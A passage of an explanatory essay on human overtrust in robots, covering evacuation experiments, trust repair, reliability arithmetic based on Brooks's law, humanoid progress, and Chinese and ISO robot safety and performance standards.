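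The volunteers may also have thought they were safe. Wagner acknowledges that it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. Someone who suspected the smoke was artificial could have followed the robot just to finish the study. The version with the broken robot counts somewhat against obedience as an explanation, because the experimenter had said the robot was not working. But that robot was then waiting in the corridor and pointing, and a cooperative volunteer could have taken this as the next instruction.

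These explanations have different practical consequences. If the label and lights caused the compliance, designers could remove them from robots that do not warrant them. If people followed because the laboratory felt safe, they would presumably be more careful in a real fire. Repeating the experiment with an unlabelled cleaning robot, or with a stranger pointing the way, would help distinguish between the explanations.

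A test outside the laboratory suggests that people can overtrust a robot even without an alarm. Booth and colleagues had a robot wait at the locked door of a university dormitory and ask unsuspecting people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals did about 80% of the time when it was carrying food. Fifteen people suspected that it might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. People misjudged what the robot might be carrying and who sent it more than what it could do, and they probably let it in partly out of politeness.

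### Simulated emergencies

In simulations by the same group, people were much quicker to abandon a bad guide. In a second maze experiment, Robinette and colleagues replaced the bonus with a simulated emergency and told 129 participants that they would survive only if they got out in time. After a good first round, 29 of 30 people chose the robot again, compared with 31 of 60 after a bad one.

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) used a virtual office and a scenario much like the later Georgia Tech experiment. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a long detour. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. Of those the robot had led directly, 71% followed it again, compared with 24% of those it had led by the detour.

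Time pressure alone cannot explain why everyone followed the physical robot, because the simulations also had a countdown. The robot's physical presence may also matter. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people working with a physical robot based their trust on its presence and on watching it directly, while people in the virtual version judged it by results. This could explain why a past detour mattered more in the simulations. But the people with the physical robot also kept its autonomy to a minimum, so physical presence does not simply make people more trusting.

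Another possibility is that the failures in the simulations were easier to recognise. In pilot tests for the maze experiments, some participants followed an endlessly searching robot for more than 15 minutes before realising it had failed, and others did not understand that a robot was stuck against a wall. The researchers dropped both failures from the main experiments. Even in the virtual office, 21 of the 58 people who had been on the detour said the robot had done a good job. People can lower their trust after a failure only if they notice it, and newcomers to a building may think a detour is the normal route.

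### Later experiments with physical robots

In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during a study with 112 unsuspecting people, and 95.28% followed a robot's guidance to a distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the conditions in more detail. A teleoperated robot led each of 14 people to a cubicle, where they read for four minutes until the alarm sounded. Twelve then followed it to the farther exit, although both exits had signs.

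This confirms that people readily follow a robot in a staged emergency, but it doesn't show that they ignore its past mistakes, because the robot in that condition had led them straight to the cubicle. Also, the only drawback to following it was a longer walk.

Most of the evacuation evidence comes from Wagner and his collaborators. In his 2021 review, he knew of only one experiment by anyone else that had tested a physical robot on human evacuees, and that robot persuaded about 12% of them to follow it. He wrote that his own group's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical robots had "mixed results". According to *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), the effects of people's earlier attitudes to automation, the type of emergency and the robot's humanlike form were still speculative. The group was developing virtual reality tests as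 a compromise between online experiments and physical ones in smoke-filled corridors.

Field studies in ordinary settings are rare. In *On Being Guided*, Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and colleagues (2026) filmed ten robot-led tours of a public gallery. Visitors tapped the robot's screen, guessed which way it would go, stepped aside and waited for the right moment to fall in behind it. The study did not test overtrust, since the robot gave no dangerous advice. But the visitors' constant small adjustments suggest that people keep interpreting a robot as they follow it, rather than simply handing over their judgement at the start.

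### When people ignore a good guide

Undertrust can also be dangerous. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner put 480 people through a virtual office fire. Either one robot led the participant all the way to the exit, or several robots stood at junctions and pointed the way. Some participants also saw a crowd run the other way. The table shows how many followed the robots.

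| | No crowd, no earlier mistake | No crowd, earlier mistake | Crowd, no earlier mistake | Crowd, earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot leads all the way | 75% | 60% | 45% | 12% |
| Robots stand and point | 27% | 19% | 2% | 3% |

When a crowd ran the other way, fewer than half the participants followed a robot that had made no mistake, and almost nobody followed the standing robots. This was not strictly undertrust, because both exits were equally far away and participants lost nothing by joining the crowd. But in a real building, a crowd at one exit can be deadly, and a robot that sends people to the other exit could save lives if they followed its directions.

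With no crowd present, 60% of participants followed a robot after it made a mistake, compared with 24% in the earlier virtual office. One likely reason is that the earlier office had a clearly marked exit nearby, while participants in the later one could not see either exit from where they started. People seem to choose among the sources of guidance available, and to be more willing to follow a doubtful robot when the alternative is an unknown corridor. "People overtrust robots" is therefore too general a summary of the evidence. Lowering everyone's trust could protect people from unreliable robots but also lead them to ignore reliable ones.

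### Robots that speak through language models

A robot that runs on a language model can hold a conversation, remember a user's preferences and give a plausible answer to almost anything, whereas the classic evacuation robots had signs, arms and a few fixed messages. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that these models often make overtrust worse. People trust a robot more readily when it is personalised, follows social norms and seems human. But the models still produce false statements and inconsistent reasoning, so the extra trust may not be warranted.

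Fluent speech also removes a useful warning. When a robot hesitates at a doorway, people can see that it may not have the right route, but a robot that speaks through a language model can describe the wrong route as smoothly as the right one.

But a robot that talks can also tell people about its limits. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) proposes that robots explain their behaviour in real time, partly with language models, to turn "blind" trust into "justified trust". This would require the explanations to be true and people to pay attention to their content, and experiments give reason to doubt that people would.

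### Apologies, promises and reasons

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested how a robot's explanations affect people during an evacuation in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020). A virtual robot led people to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route. When the emergency began, the robot pointed one way and asked people to follow it, while a crowd ran the other way.

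| What the robot said | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| A polite request to follow | 22% |
| The same request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The figure for the silent robot comes from the group's earlier experiment. The small differences between a silent robot, a plain request and the empty reason "because I am a robot" could be due to chance. The claim about the closest exit was false, since the two exits were equally far away, but it clearly worked. In a second experiment, a much longer explanation persuaded no more people than this claim did and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

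Apologies can work equally well even if the robot has not improved. In their 2015 virtual office experiment, Robinette and colleagues had the robot that took a detour apologise or promise to do better, either on arrival at the meeting room or during the emergency. On arrival, neither message reliably made people more likely to follow the robot. During the emergency, both made people about as likely to follow it as a robot that had never made a mistake, and so did the false statement "This exit is closer". The robot promised to be a better guide "next time" on arrival and "this time" during the emergency, with no other change in wording. The researchers suggest that "next time" may never come, while "this time" is a commitment about a decision the person is making at that moment.

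Researchers call this trust repair, and it is useful when a reliable robot has made an isolated mistake. But the robot in the experiment had shown no sign of improvement, so the apology restored trust that should arguably have stayed low. A company could easily add such apologies to a product, and people would probably use it more as a result. It would be sensible to let a robot ask for renewed trust only when its makers have found and fixed the fault, or when it can truthfully say that the cause no longer applies. Unlike "I'm very sorry", an explanation such as "I took a wrong turn because the map was old, and I now have the new one" gives a person something relevant to judge.

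### Lowering trust where it is too high

There is less evidence on how to lower trust selectively. One idea is for the robot to state its confidence. In the hospital example, the cart could show the nurse that it completes only 60% of trips through the crowded corridor, and she would know to walk with it. This works only if the figure is accurate for that corridor at that time of day. A cart that reported its overall average of 85% would wrongly discourage her from sending it alone in the lift, and one that reported 95% everywhere would increase overtrust.

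Warnings are another possibility, and the results on apologies suggest giving them at the moment of decision. A car might warn its driver of a difficult left turn ahead and suggest taking over, though a driver who has stopped watching the road may need more time than the warning gives. However, Robinette and colleagues tested messages that encouraged people to follow the robot, and a discouraging message may not benefit from the same timing. Warnings also have to be short. Penn State's *CAREER* project, subtitled "No Time to Explain", studies robots that actively prevent overtrust during emergencies.

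Letting people see the robot fail had the largest measured effect. It roughly halved use of the robot in the simulated emergency maze, and in the virtual office it cut the rate at which people followed the robot from 71% to 24%. It had no visible effect in the physical experiment. Failures also seem to lower trust indiscriminately. In the maze, people abandoned a guide that eventually found the exit about as often as one that never did. A new owner who sees a robot drop one glass might stop using it for laundry as well, which would replace overtrust with undertrust.

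*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes that new users experience a robot's limits in structured first sessions before they use it unsupervised. These sessions would reduce overtrust by showing the conditions in which the robot fails, and undertrust by demonstrating what it does well. The paper also recommends standard signals for robots' abilities and limits, similar to traffic signals, so that people do not have to learn new ones for each robot. Both proposals are sensible but need testing over months, because software updates change a robot's abilities and may make what users learned in the first session out of date.

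Some designers have reasons to increase trust instead. Wagner's review advises that evacuation robots should "be authoritative", with beacon lights and forceful gestures, because people often ignore alarms and stay at their desks. Wagner also warns that evacuees may follow a broken or lost robot into greater danger, and so puts "do no harm" first and recommends deploying such robots only after developers have shown that the robots will not make an evacuation more dangerous. This is the right order, because an authoritative robot discourages people from checking its advice, so its makers must check more in advance.

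### Inverse laws for users

Rules against overtrust can also bind the people who do the trusting. In *Three Inverse Laws of AI*, published in 2026, Susam Pal reverses Asimov's arrangement and addresses the laws to humans:

1. Humans must not anthropomorphise AI systems, meaning that they must not attribute emotions, intentions or moral agency to them.
2. Humans must not "blindly trust" what AI systems produce.
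3. Humans must remain fully responsible and accountable for the consequences of using AI systems.

Pal writes mainly about chatbots but defines "robot" broadly enough to include any machine or program that performs complex tasks automatically. His second law requires people to check answers independently, and more carefully when a mistake would be more serious. His third rules out the excuse that "the AI told us to do it". He also thinks vendors should make chatbots sound slightly more robotic, but wants users to protect themselves whether or not vendors do.

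The laws are harder to follow in a smoke-filled building than at a desk, because an evacuee cannot inspect both exits the way a reader can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it. Pal admits that the third law is difficult to apply to self-driving cars, which often act faster than a person could intervene. In such cases, he holds the system's designers responsible. Many robots act just as quickly, so the duties his laws assign to users often fall to builders instead.

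Only weak evidence suggests that telling people to be careful reduces overtrust. Some Georgia Tech volunteers followed a robot after hearing that it had broken down, and most of the people who suspected a bomb at the dormitory opened the door anyway. The disclosures in Nakajima's video experiment barely reduced people's overestimates of robots. None of these experiments tested Pal's laws directly. Pal complains that existing warnings about AI are brief and inconspicuous, and more prominent ones might work better.

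"Do not trust blindly" is also weak advice because few people think they are doing so. The volunteers at Georgia Tech had reasons to trust the robot, such as its label and the assumption that someone had programmed it properly. Pal's advice to check more when more is at stake is more useful, because an organisation can turn it into a specific instruction. A hospital could tell its nurses to walk with the cart whenever the corridor is crowded or the load is blood. Nurses would not have to estimate the cart's reliability, but the hospital would have to measure it.

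## Reliability: how often a robot must succeed, and how to show it

To decide when nurses should walk with a robot cart, a hospital has to know how often the cart fails. In his third law, Brooks estimates that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration of the target task before it is reliable enough to work unaccompanied. By then it should be cheap, its makers should know its limits, and it should succeed 99.9% of the time. Each further ten years should add another nine, raising the success rate to 99.99% and then 99.999%.

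### The law as a formula

If *t* is the number of years since the demonstration, the law gives a failure rate of

10^−(2 + *t*/10), for *t* of at least 10.

After thirty years, one attempt in 100,000 would fail. Along this curve the failure rate halves about every three years. Brooks states the law only in words, as a rule of thumb from almost five decades of experience, and did not fit it to data. The smooth curve between the decades is an added assumption. The formula also does not hold for earlier years, since it would give 99% success at *t* = 0, the day of the demonstration. Because Brooks writes "10+ years", the dates are the earliest he expects.

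Brooks says he has rarely seen a technology reach a deployed robot within ten years of its demonstration. Engineers first have to learn where a method fails, then spend years building the product to prevent those failures. Ordinary software is easier to make reliable because a computer executes the same instruction the same way every time, whereas a robot has to handle changes in its surroundings, such as a cup that is two centimetres from where it was yesterday.

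The ten years apply to each technology separately, so a new product can be built from technologies that are already mature. In his 2025 slides, Brooks gives separate dates for the technologies in a warehouse robot. Planning a path across a flat map was ready 20 years ago, steering around moving obstacles matured over the last ten years, and building maps from camera images in the last three. A cart that combines them could be reliable in its first year on sale. If the law is right, a humanoid that depends on a recently demonstrated hand could not be reliable until the hand has had its own ten years.

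### What another nine is worth

The table shows what different success rates would mean for a household robot that does 50 tasks a day.

| Success rate | Failures at 50 tasks a day | Chance that five steps in a row all succeed | Failure-free trials needed to show the rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 a day | 59% | 29 |
| 99% | 1 every 2 days | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 every 20 days | 99.5% | 2,995 |
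| 99.99% | 1 every 200 days | 99.95% | 29,956 |

The third column matters because most chores have several steps. To put away a plate, a robot might have to find it, grip it, lift it, carry it and set it down. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

This assumes that the steps fail independently and that the robot gets one attempt at each. A robot that detects a missed grip and tries again does much better. With one retry, a 90% step becomes a 99% step, and the whole chore succeeds 95% of the time. But a robot can retry only after a failure that it can detect and undo, so retrying doesn't help if it breaks a glass.

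Brooks's standard is that a robot must appear to work every time, so that customers expect it to succeed by default. He imagines a robot on its 8,354th attempt at the same job, with no graduate students around to help. At 50 tasks a day, that attempt comes in the sixth month. By then, a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time would have failed about eight times, which many owners would probably forgive, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would have failed more than 800 times.

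### How many trials it takes

If a robot's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is *p*ⁿ. To show a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, a tester needs a run of successes so long that any worse robot would have less than a 5% chance of completing it. That takes 2,995 trials. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a close estimate, in this case 3/0.001, or 3,000. If the robot fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,750 trials, and if it fails twice, to about 6,300.

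One robot doing 50 tasks a day would need 60 days for 3,000 trials, and 600 days for the 30,000 it would take to show a 99.99% success rate. A robot that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time would probably fail the 3,000-trial test, because it has only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. For an even chance of passing, a robot would need a true success rate of about 99.98%.

The trials also have to resemble the job. Folding three thousand towels in one laundry room, under the same lighting, is weak evidence that a robot will succeed in another room. Strictly, a software update halfway through the trials means starting again, because the earlier results came from a robot running different software.

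By this standard, a video of one success, even if it was the first take, rules out only success rates below 5%. If the company filmed 20 takes and published the best, a robot that works one time in ten would have an 88% chance of producing at least one good clip, and viewers could not tell it from a robot that works 999 times in 1,000. An uncut video of 100 successes in a row would support a claim of 97% reliability.

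Some companies now want more realistic demonstrations. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in November that the next public demonstration of its Optimus humanoid should reflect how the robot responds to people on an ordinary day, according to *马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Such a demonstration would address the problem of staging, but a few dozen conversations and chores would still be a small sample for judging reliability.

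### Failure rates and injury rates

A success rate measures how often a robot completes its task, not how often it causes harm. Most failures hurt nobody, such as leaving a sock on the floor, and a robot can cause harm even when it succeeds, for instance by running into someone's ankle while delivering a tray.

Suppose that one failure in 10,000 injures someone. A robot that does 50 tasks a day at 99.9% success fails about 18 times a year, so its owner could expect an injury roughly once in 550 years. A million such robots would injure about 1,800 people a year, and at 90% success they would injure about 180,000. Better reliability reduces injuries, but a manufacturer may be able to reduce them sooner by making each failure less dangerous, for example with a lighter arm or slower movement near people.

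Trials alone can hardly establish that a robot is safe. For example, showing that a robot causes an injury no more than once in 10 million tasks would take about 30 million tasks without an injury, or 600 days for a test fleet of 1,000 robots. Manufacturers therefore also have to show safety through the design, by working out what the robot could do if a part failed and limiting the damage in advance.

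### Pass marks in China, test methods at ISO

China's first six national standards for humanoids set explicit success rates. According to the *Beijing Daily*'s *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot should succeed at least 90% of the time when picking up rigid objects with one arm, and 85% when the objects are fragile or change shape. It should also walk at 1 metre per second on flat ground and extract information from its surroundings with 95% accuracy. The standards take effect on 1 April 2027. They are only "recommended", according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026), so manufacturers don't have to follow them.

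These numbers are far below 99.9%. A robot that only just met them would have a 44% chance of moving five wine glasses in a row without failing. If it emptied a dishwasher of 20 glasses, it would fail with three of them on average. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on movement, told the *Beijing Daily* that the figures set a "floor" and not a "ceiling". Such a minimum helps buyers exclude the weakest machines and compare suppliers, who have so far counted things like parcels sorted per hour in different ways. But buyers may mistake compliance with a national standard for proof that a robot is ready for work.

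Factories need higher reliability. A planning template for a Chinese government programme of real-world robot trials includes a sample job in which a robot plugs test connectors carrying several hundred volts into battery packs. The robot must succeed at least 99% of the time and take no more than 15 seconds per operation. At those limits, it would still fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift of 1,920 operations, and a person would presumably have to deal with each failure.

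A pass mark also means little without a fixed number of trials. If a laboratory tested ten grasps and required at least nine successes, a robot with a true success rate of 80% would pass 38% of the time. China began drafting separate standards for test methods in August 2026, according to the *Securities Times*. One of the six finished standards covers simulated testing, which China Central Television (CCTV) says will make results reproducible. Simulation makes 3,000 trials easy to run, but *Scientific American* points out that a robot that does a task easily in a simulator can fail at it in reality because of friction, soft materials or odd lighting.

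ISO's new standard for legged robots, approved on 24 July 2026, provides test methods but no general pass mark. According to ISO (2026), it describes how to specify and evaluate the movement of a complete robot, mainly one with two, four or more legs, and testers choose which kinds of performance to measure. CCTV explains that the tests include stairs, slopes and obstacles because a robot that walks well on a flat floor may do badly on a staircase. CCTV also says the standard evaluates perception and decisions, which is broader than the scope ISO gives.

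Qiao Bo, who convened the ISO group on legged robots, told the *Economic Daily* that assessment would come to rely on data instead of impressions and videos. The World Humanoid Robot Games already use the methods for scoring, and a Chinese certification scheme has adopted some of the tests. But ISO states that the standard is not intended for verifying safety requirements, so a robot that climbs the test stairs perfectly could still be unsafe to stand beside.

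China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including methods for grading their capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Xinhua also reports that reflections and dust disrupt robots' perception in factories, so a grade from a clean test hall may not hold on a production line.

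### Robot vacuums and driverless taxis

Robot vacuums are the most successful home robots. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Sales on this scale suggest that customers find the machines reliable enough, but they don't show how often the machines succeed. Vacuuming also tolerates failure, since the robot can clean a missed corner the next day. A vacuum that ran daily and got stuck on a cable once a month would fall short of 99.9% reliability, and plenty of people would still buy it. Robot vacuums are therefore better evidence for Brooks's emphasis on patient development than for his 99.9% figure.

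Driverless taxis show how much the law depends on when the clock starts. Besides the 1987 talk about motorway driving and Brooks's own ride in 2012, his essay on time scales mentions a 2007 competition, the DARPA Urban Challenge, as the point when people began to think such cars might be practical. The formula gives these failure rates for 2026:

| Demonstration that starts the clock | Years to 2026 | Predicted failure rate |
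|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving, 1987 | 39 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 19 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Brooks's ride, 2012 | 14 | 1 in 2,500 |

The highest and lowest predictions differ by a factor of more than 300. The failure rate also depends on the unit used. A car that fails at one junction in 2,500 fails on about one trip in 50 if an average trip crosses 50 junctions. Remote staff also resolve some failures before passengers notice, so passengers see fewer failures than the car would have alone. Given the choice of prediction, unit and whether to count remote help, almost any record could be made to fit the law.

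The taxis also show that multiplying probabilities can mislead, because failures that are rare and manageable one at a time can happen together when they have a common cause. An average success rate doesn't reveal this risk. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but so many sent staff confirmation requests at once that replies were slow and cars blocked junctions. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes the company's explanation.

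Rare harm can stop or shrink a robot taxi service. Waymo stopped using freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks. A taxi from its former rival Cruise dragged a person, whom another car had just hit, for tens of feet. General Motors suspended Cruise's service in late 2023 and closed the company a year later. These events do not establish how dangerous the taxis are, which would require comparing their injuries per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. Even a taxi that injures fewer people than a human driver does could block more junctions.

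### Humanoids in homes and factories

The best recent result for household work comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids. On 17 September 2026 it reported that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not seen before (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as completed only if they finished the whole job. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%.

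This test is much more demanding than a video because the robot must complete whole tasks in unfamiliar homes. If each job consisted of five equally hard steps, a 56% success rate would correspond to 89% per step, close to the Chinese minimum for rigid objects. But to reach 99.9%, the robot would have to cut its failure rate from 44% to 0.1%, a 440-fold reduction that means halving it almost nine times.

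Rapid progress at this stage doesn't contradict Brooks, whose law already implies fast early gains. A technology that went from 56% to 99.9% success in ten years would have to halve its failure rate about every 14 months, much faster than the three years per halving that the law gives afterwards. A humanoid would contradict the law if it reached 99.9% at such chores, cheaply and in ordinary homes, well before the mid-2030s.

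Tesla expects to be much quicker. In November 2026, Musk said Optimus would take out rubbish, wash dishes and put them away within 12 to 18 months, IT之家 reports. A month earlier he had postponed customer deliveries to late 2027, citing problems with hands, durability and AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Neither date comes with a success rate, so Tesla could meet both with a robot that still makes mistakes every day.

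### The case for a shorter timetable

The argument against Brooks is that robots now learn their skills, and one general model can improve at many tasks at once. In the past, engineers might have spent ten years on towels and ten more on dishes. If most of what a model learns from towels also helps with dishes, it has already learned much of what it needs for dishes before anyone demonstrates that task.

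Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) has the strongest evidence for this. The company tracks robot policies, the software that decides a robot's movements. By November 2026 the best policy could do 43% of the tasks on five benchmarks with a success rate of 80% or more, up from 25% three months earlier. In the year before that, it had risen only from 17% to 25%. Performance on precision tasks, which had not measurably improved during that year, rose sharply in those three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. If the pace continues, Playground expects the best policy to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a major real-robot benchmark within a year.

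Playground estimates that frontier capabilities double every five weeks. If the odds of success on a single task doubled that fast, a robot would go from 80% to 99.9% in about 40 weeks. But Playground's index measures a policy's odds of beating an older policy, not its odds of completing a task, and Playground acknowledges that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Benchmarks are also too small to measure success rates as high as 99.9%. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid in ten kinds of task. They practise each task five times, keep only their notes and code, and then face ten new scenes. This is a good test of learning, but a perfect score in ten scenes would establish only that the success rate is at least 74%.

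People handle objects largely by touch, but most companies train their humanoids on video or remote control, which record little or no touch or force. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more of this data will not produce human dexterity. Figure has since begun spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*.

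The jump from 9% to 56% shows that data on human behaviour helps more than a reader of Brooks's essay might expect, but it doesn't settle his point about touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson explaining that a robot can fold towels with simple pinching grips, no sense of touch and a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres. Figure's other tasks, making beds and tidying, seem to need similarly little touch or precision. Buttoning a shirt would be a better test of the disagreement.

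In general, the later nines are also likely to take longer because the remaining failures have many rare causes. Early on, a few common faults cause most failures, so one fix can remove many of them. To see a one-in-10,000 failure ten times, engineers need about 100,000 attempts, which would take one robot more than five years at 50 tasks a day.

A fleet of 1,000 robots would make those attempts in two days. This seems the best reason to doubt that the law's ten years are fixed, because the number of attempts matters more here than the number of years. Tesla was reportedly making hundreds of Optimus robots a week by November, for its own factories and for collecting training data (IT之家 says none had gone to outside customers). Fleets help less in testing for wear. Brooks reports that one of his Sawyer factory robots ran for 35,236 hours before it was retired in late 2025, and a company cannot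 easily find out in six months whether a new hand will last that long.

The 2026 results are therefore a good reason to expect that robots will do many chores correctly most of the time within a few years. They provide little evidence yet about whether robots will succeed 99.9% of the time. When a reader asked Brooks in August whether generative AI was shortening these cycles, he gave a weaker answer. He called the idea the "this time is different" mistake and cited earlier technologies, but did not discuss what learned control might change.

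### Brooks's record as a forecaster

Brooks published predictions with dates attached on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. The table shows those most relevant to robots, with his mid-2026 assessments unless otherwise noted.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
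| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home | Not before 2026 | None by mid-2026; Figure reported its home trials in September |
| Robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Demonstration not before 2025, deployment not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
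| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Undecided |

Brooks's record is good, and he has sometimes made his predictions easier to prove wrong. For example, he originally meant taxis with no human help, but he now counts services with remote operators. Figure's trials don't refute his prediction about homes, because 2026 was the earliest date he allowed and the published tasks did not obviously include stairs or narrow gaps between furniture.

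The scoring still favours a pessimist, because slow progress can never falsify a prediction that something will not happen before a certain year. Predictions that something will happen by a certain year are riskier, and Brooks has done worse on those. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now thinks that prediction is in serious danger of failing. Complex hardware can also occasionally scale up much faster than he expects. He admits in his January scorecard that he missed the rise of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

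In mid-2026, Brooks declared all three of his 2028 predictions correct, 18 months early. He based this, for the two about care and parcels, on eight years without visible progress. Within weeks, the benchmark scores that Playground tracks began their fastest rise. He will probably still be right, because 2028 was only 13 months away in December and a product for frail people needs long testing, but a lack of past progress is poor evidence once the pace has changed.

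More recently, in March 2025, he predicted that the dexterity of deployable humanoids will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. This will be hard to score because people may disagree about what counts as pathetic. A measurable threshold would solve that problem, such as whether a humanoid on sale in 2036 can button a shirt 999 times out of 1,000.

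## Physical safety standards and robots that can fall

Safety standards describe how manufacturers can identify a robot's dangers in advance and limit them through design. Their methods suit machines that become harmless when someone cuts the power, such as most factory robots. But a robot that must keep balancing to stay upright becomes more dangerous without power, because it falls.

### From a list of hazards to a warning label

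Safety standards for machines share a common procedure, which ISO 12100 sets out for machinery in general. For a cart that delivers meals in a hospital, it would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer describes the job: where the cart will run, how fast, among whom, and how people might foreseeably misuse it, for example by letting a child ride on it.
2. Its engineers list the hazards. The cart could run into someone's ankle, tip over on a ramp or trap a hand against a door.
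3. They estimate each risk from how bad the injury could be, how often people come near the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. A knock that bruises a nurse could make a frail patient fall and break a hip.
4. They reduce the risk through the design, with a lower top speed, rounded corners and a heavy battery close to the floor.
5. They guard against what is left, for instance with a bumper that stops the wheels on contact.
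6. They warn people about any remaining risk through labels, a manual and training.
7. They test whether the measures work, and start again if a measure has created a new hazard.

The three kinds of protection are in order of priority, so a manufacturer should not rely on a warning if it could reasonably have changed the design. A lower top speed, for example, protects even people who never read the manual. The experiments on overtrust also support this rule, since some volunteers followed a robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken.

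This procedure requires much less of the robot than Asimov's First Law does. The bumper stops the cart whether it touches a patient or a pillar, so the cart does not have to recognise people or foresee harm. The engineers identified the possible harms months earlier and left records that an inspector can check. The procedure also allows some risk to remain, which the First Law does not. The manufacturer or a standards committee, rather than the patient, usually decides how much risk is acceptable.

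A protective device must be reliable. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the revised standard for service robots, bases the required reliability of each safety function on the severity of the possible injury, the probability of the hazard and the chance of avoiding it. At level "d", a common requirement for robots, a function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years for one machine. Engineers instead use simple parts with known failure rates, often in pairs so that one can stop the machine if the other fails.

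### Keeping a distance from an industrial robot

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the whole installation, including the gripper and whatever it holds. The revision of part 1 went to its final ballot in October 2024, according to ISO, and both parts came out in 2025. The new edition includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work near people. It also replaces the term "collaborative robots" with "collaborative applications", because even an arm that moves gently is dangerous when it holds a knife. Murphy and Woods had a similar reason for applying their first law to the whole work system.

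Factories traditionally put a fence around a robot. ISO 10218 offers two main ways to do without one. In the first, called speed and separation monitoring, sensors track people, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The protective distance *S* has to cover all the movement that can happen before the robot is still:

*S* = *v*(*r* + *s*) + *ur* + *b* + *c* + *z*

The table explains the terms and gives invented but realistic values for an arm moving at 1 metre per second.

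| Term | Meaning | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*(*r* + *s*) | How far a person walks at speed *v* while the robot reacts (*r*) and stops (*s*) | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.4 s) | 0.80 m |
| *ur* | How far the robot moves at speed *u* before it starts braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| *b* | How far it moves while braking | | 0.20 m |
| *c* | How far someone could reach past the sensor before it detects them | | 0.85 m |
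| *z* | Errors in measuring where the person and the robot are | | 0.15 m |
| *S* | Protective distance | | 2.10 m |

The standard assumption is that people walk at 1.6 m/s if the system does not measure their speed. In this example, the robot's movement accounts for only 0.3 metres of the total. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s would still reduce the distance to about 1.6 metres, mainly because it could stop in half the time and the person would not get as far. A better sensor could save more, because the 0.85-metre allowance is for a scanner near the floor that detects legs but not an outstretched arm.

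The method needs space, and it interrupts the work whenever someone walks past. It works better for a robot that people approach a few times an hour than for one that hands them parts all day.

### Limits on contact

The other method, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch people but limits how hard it can press or hit them. ISO/TS 15066 gave separate limits for 29 points on the body. The table shows some of them in newtons (N). Ten newtons is roughly the weight of one kilogram.

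| Body part | Force when the robot traps it | Force in a brief impact | Pressure when trapped, per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No value | 110 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N (breastbone) |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 190 N (back of the hand) |
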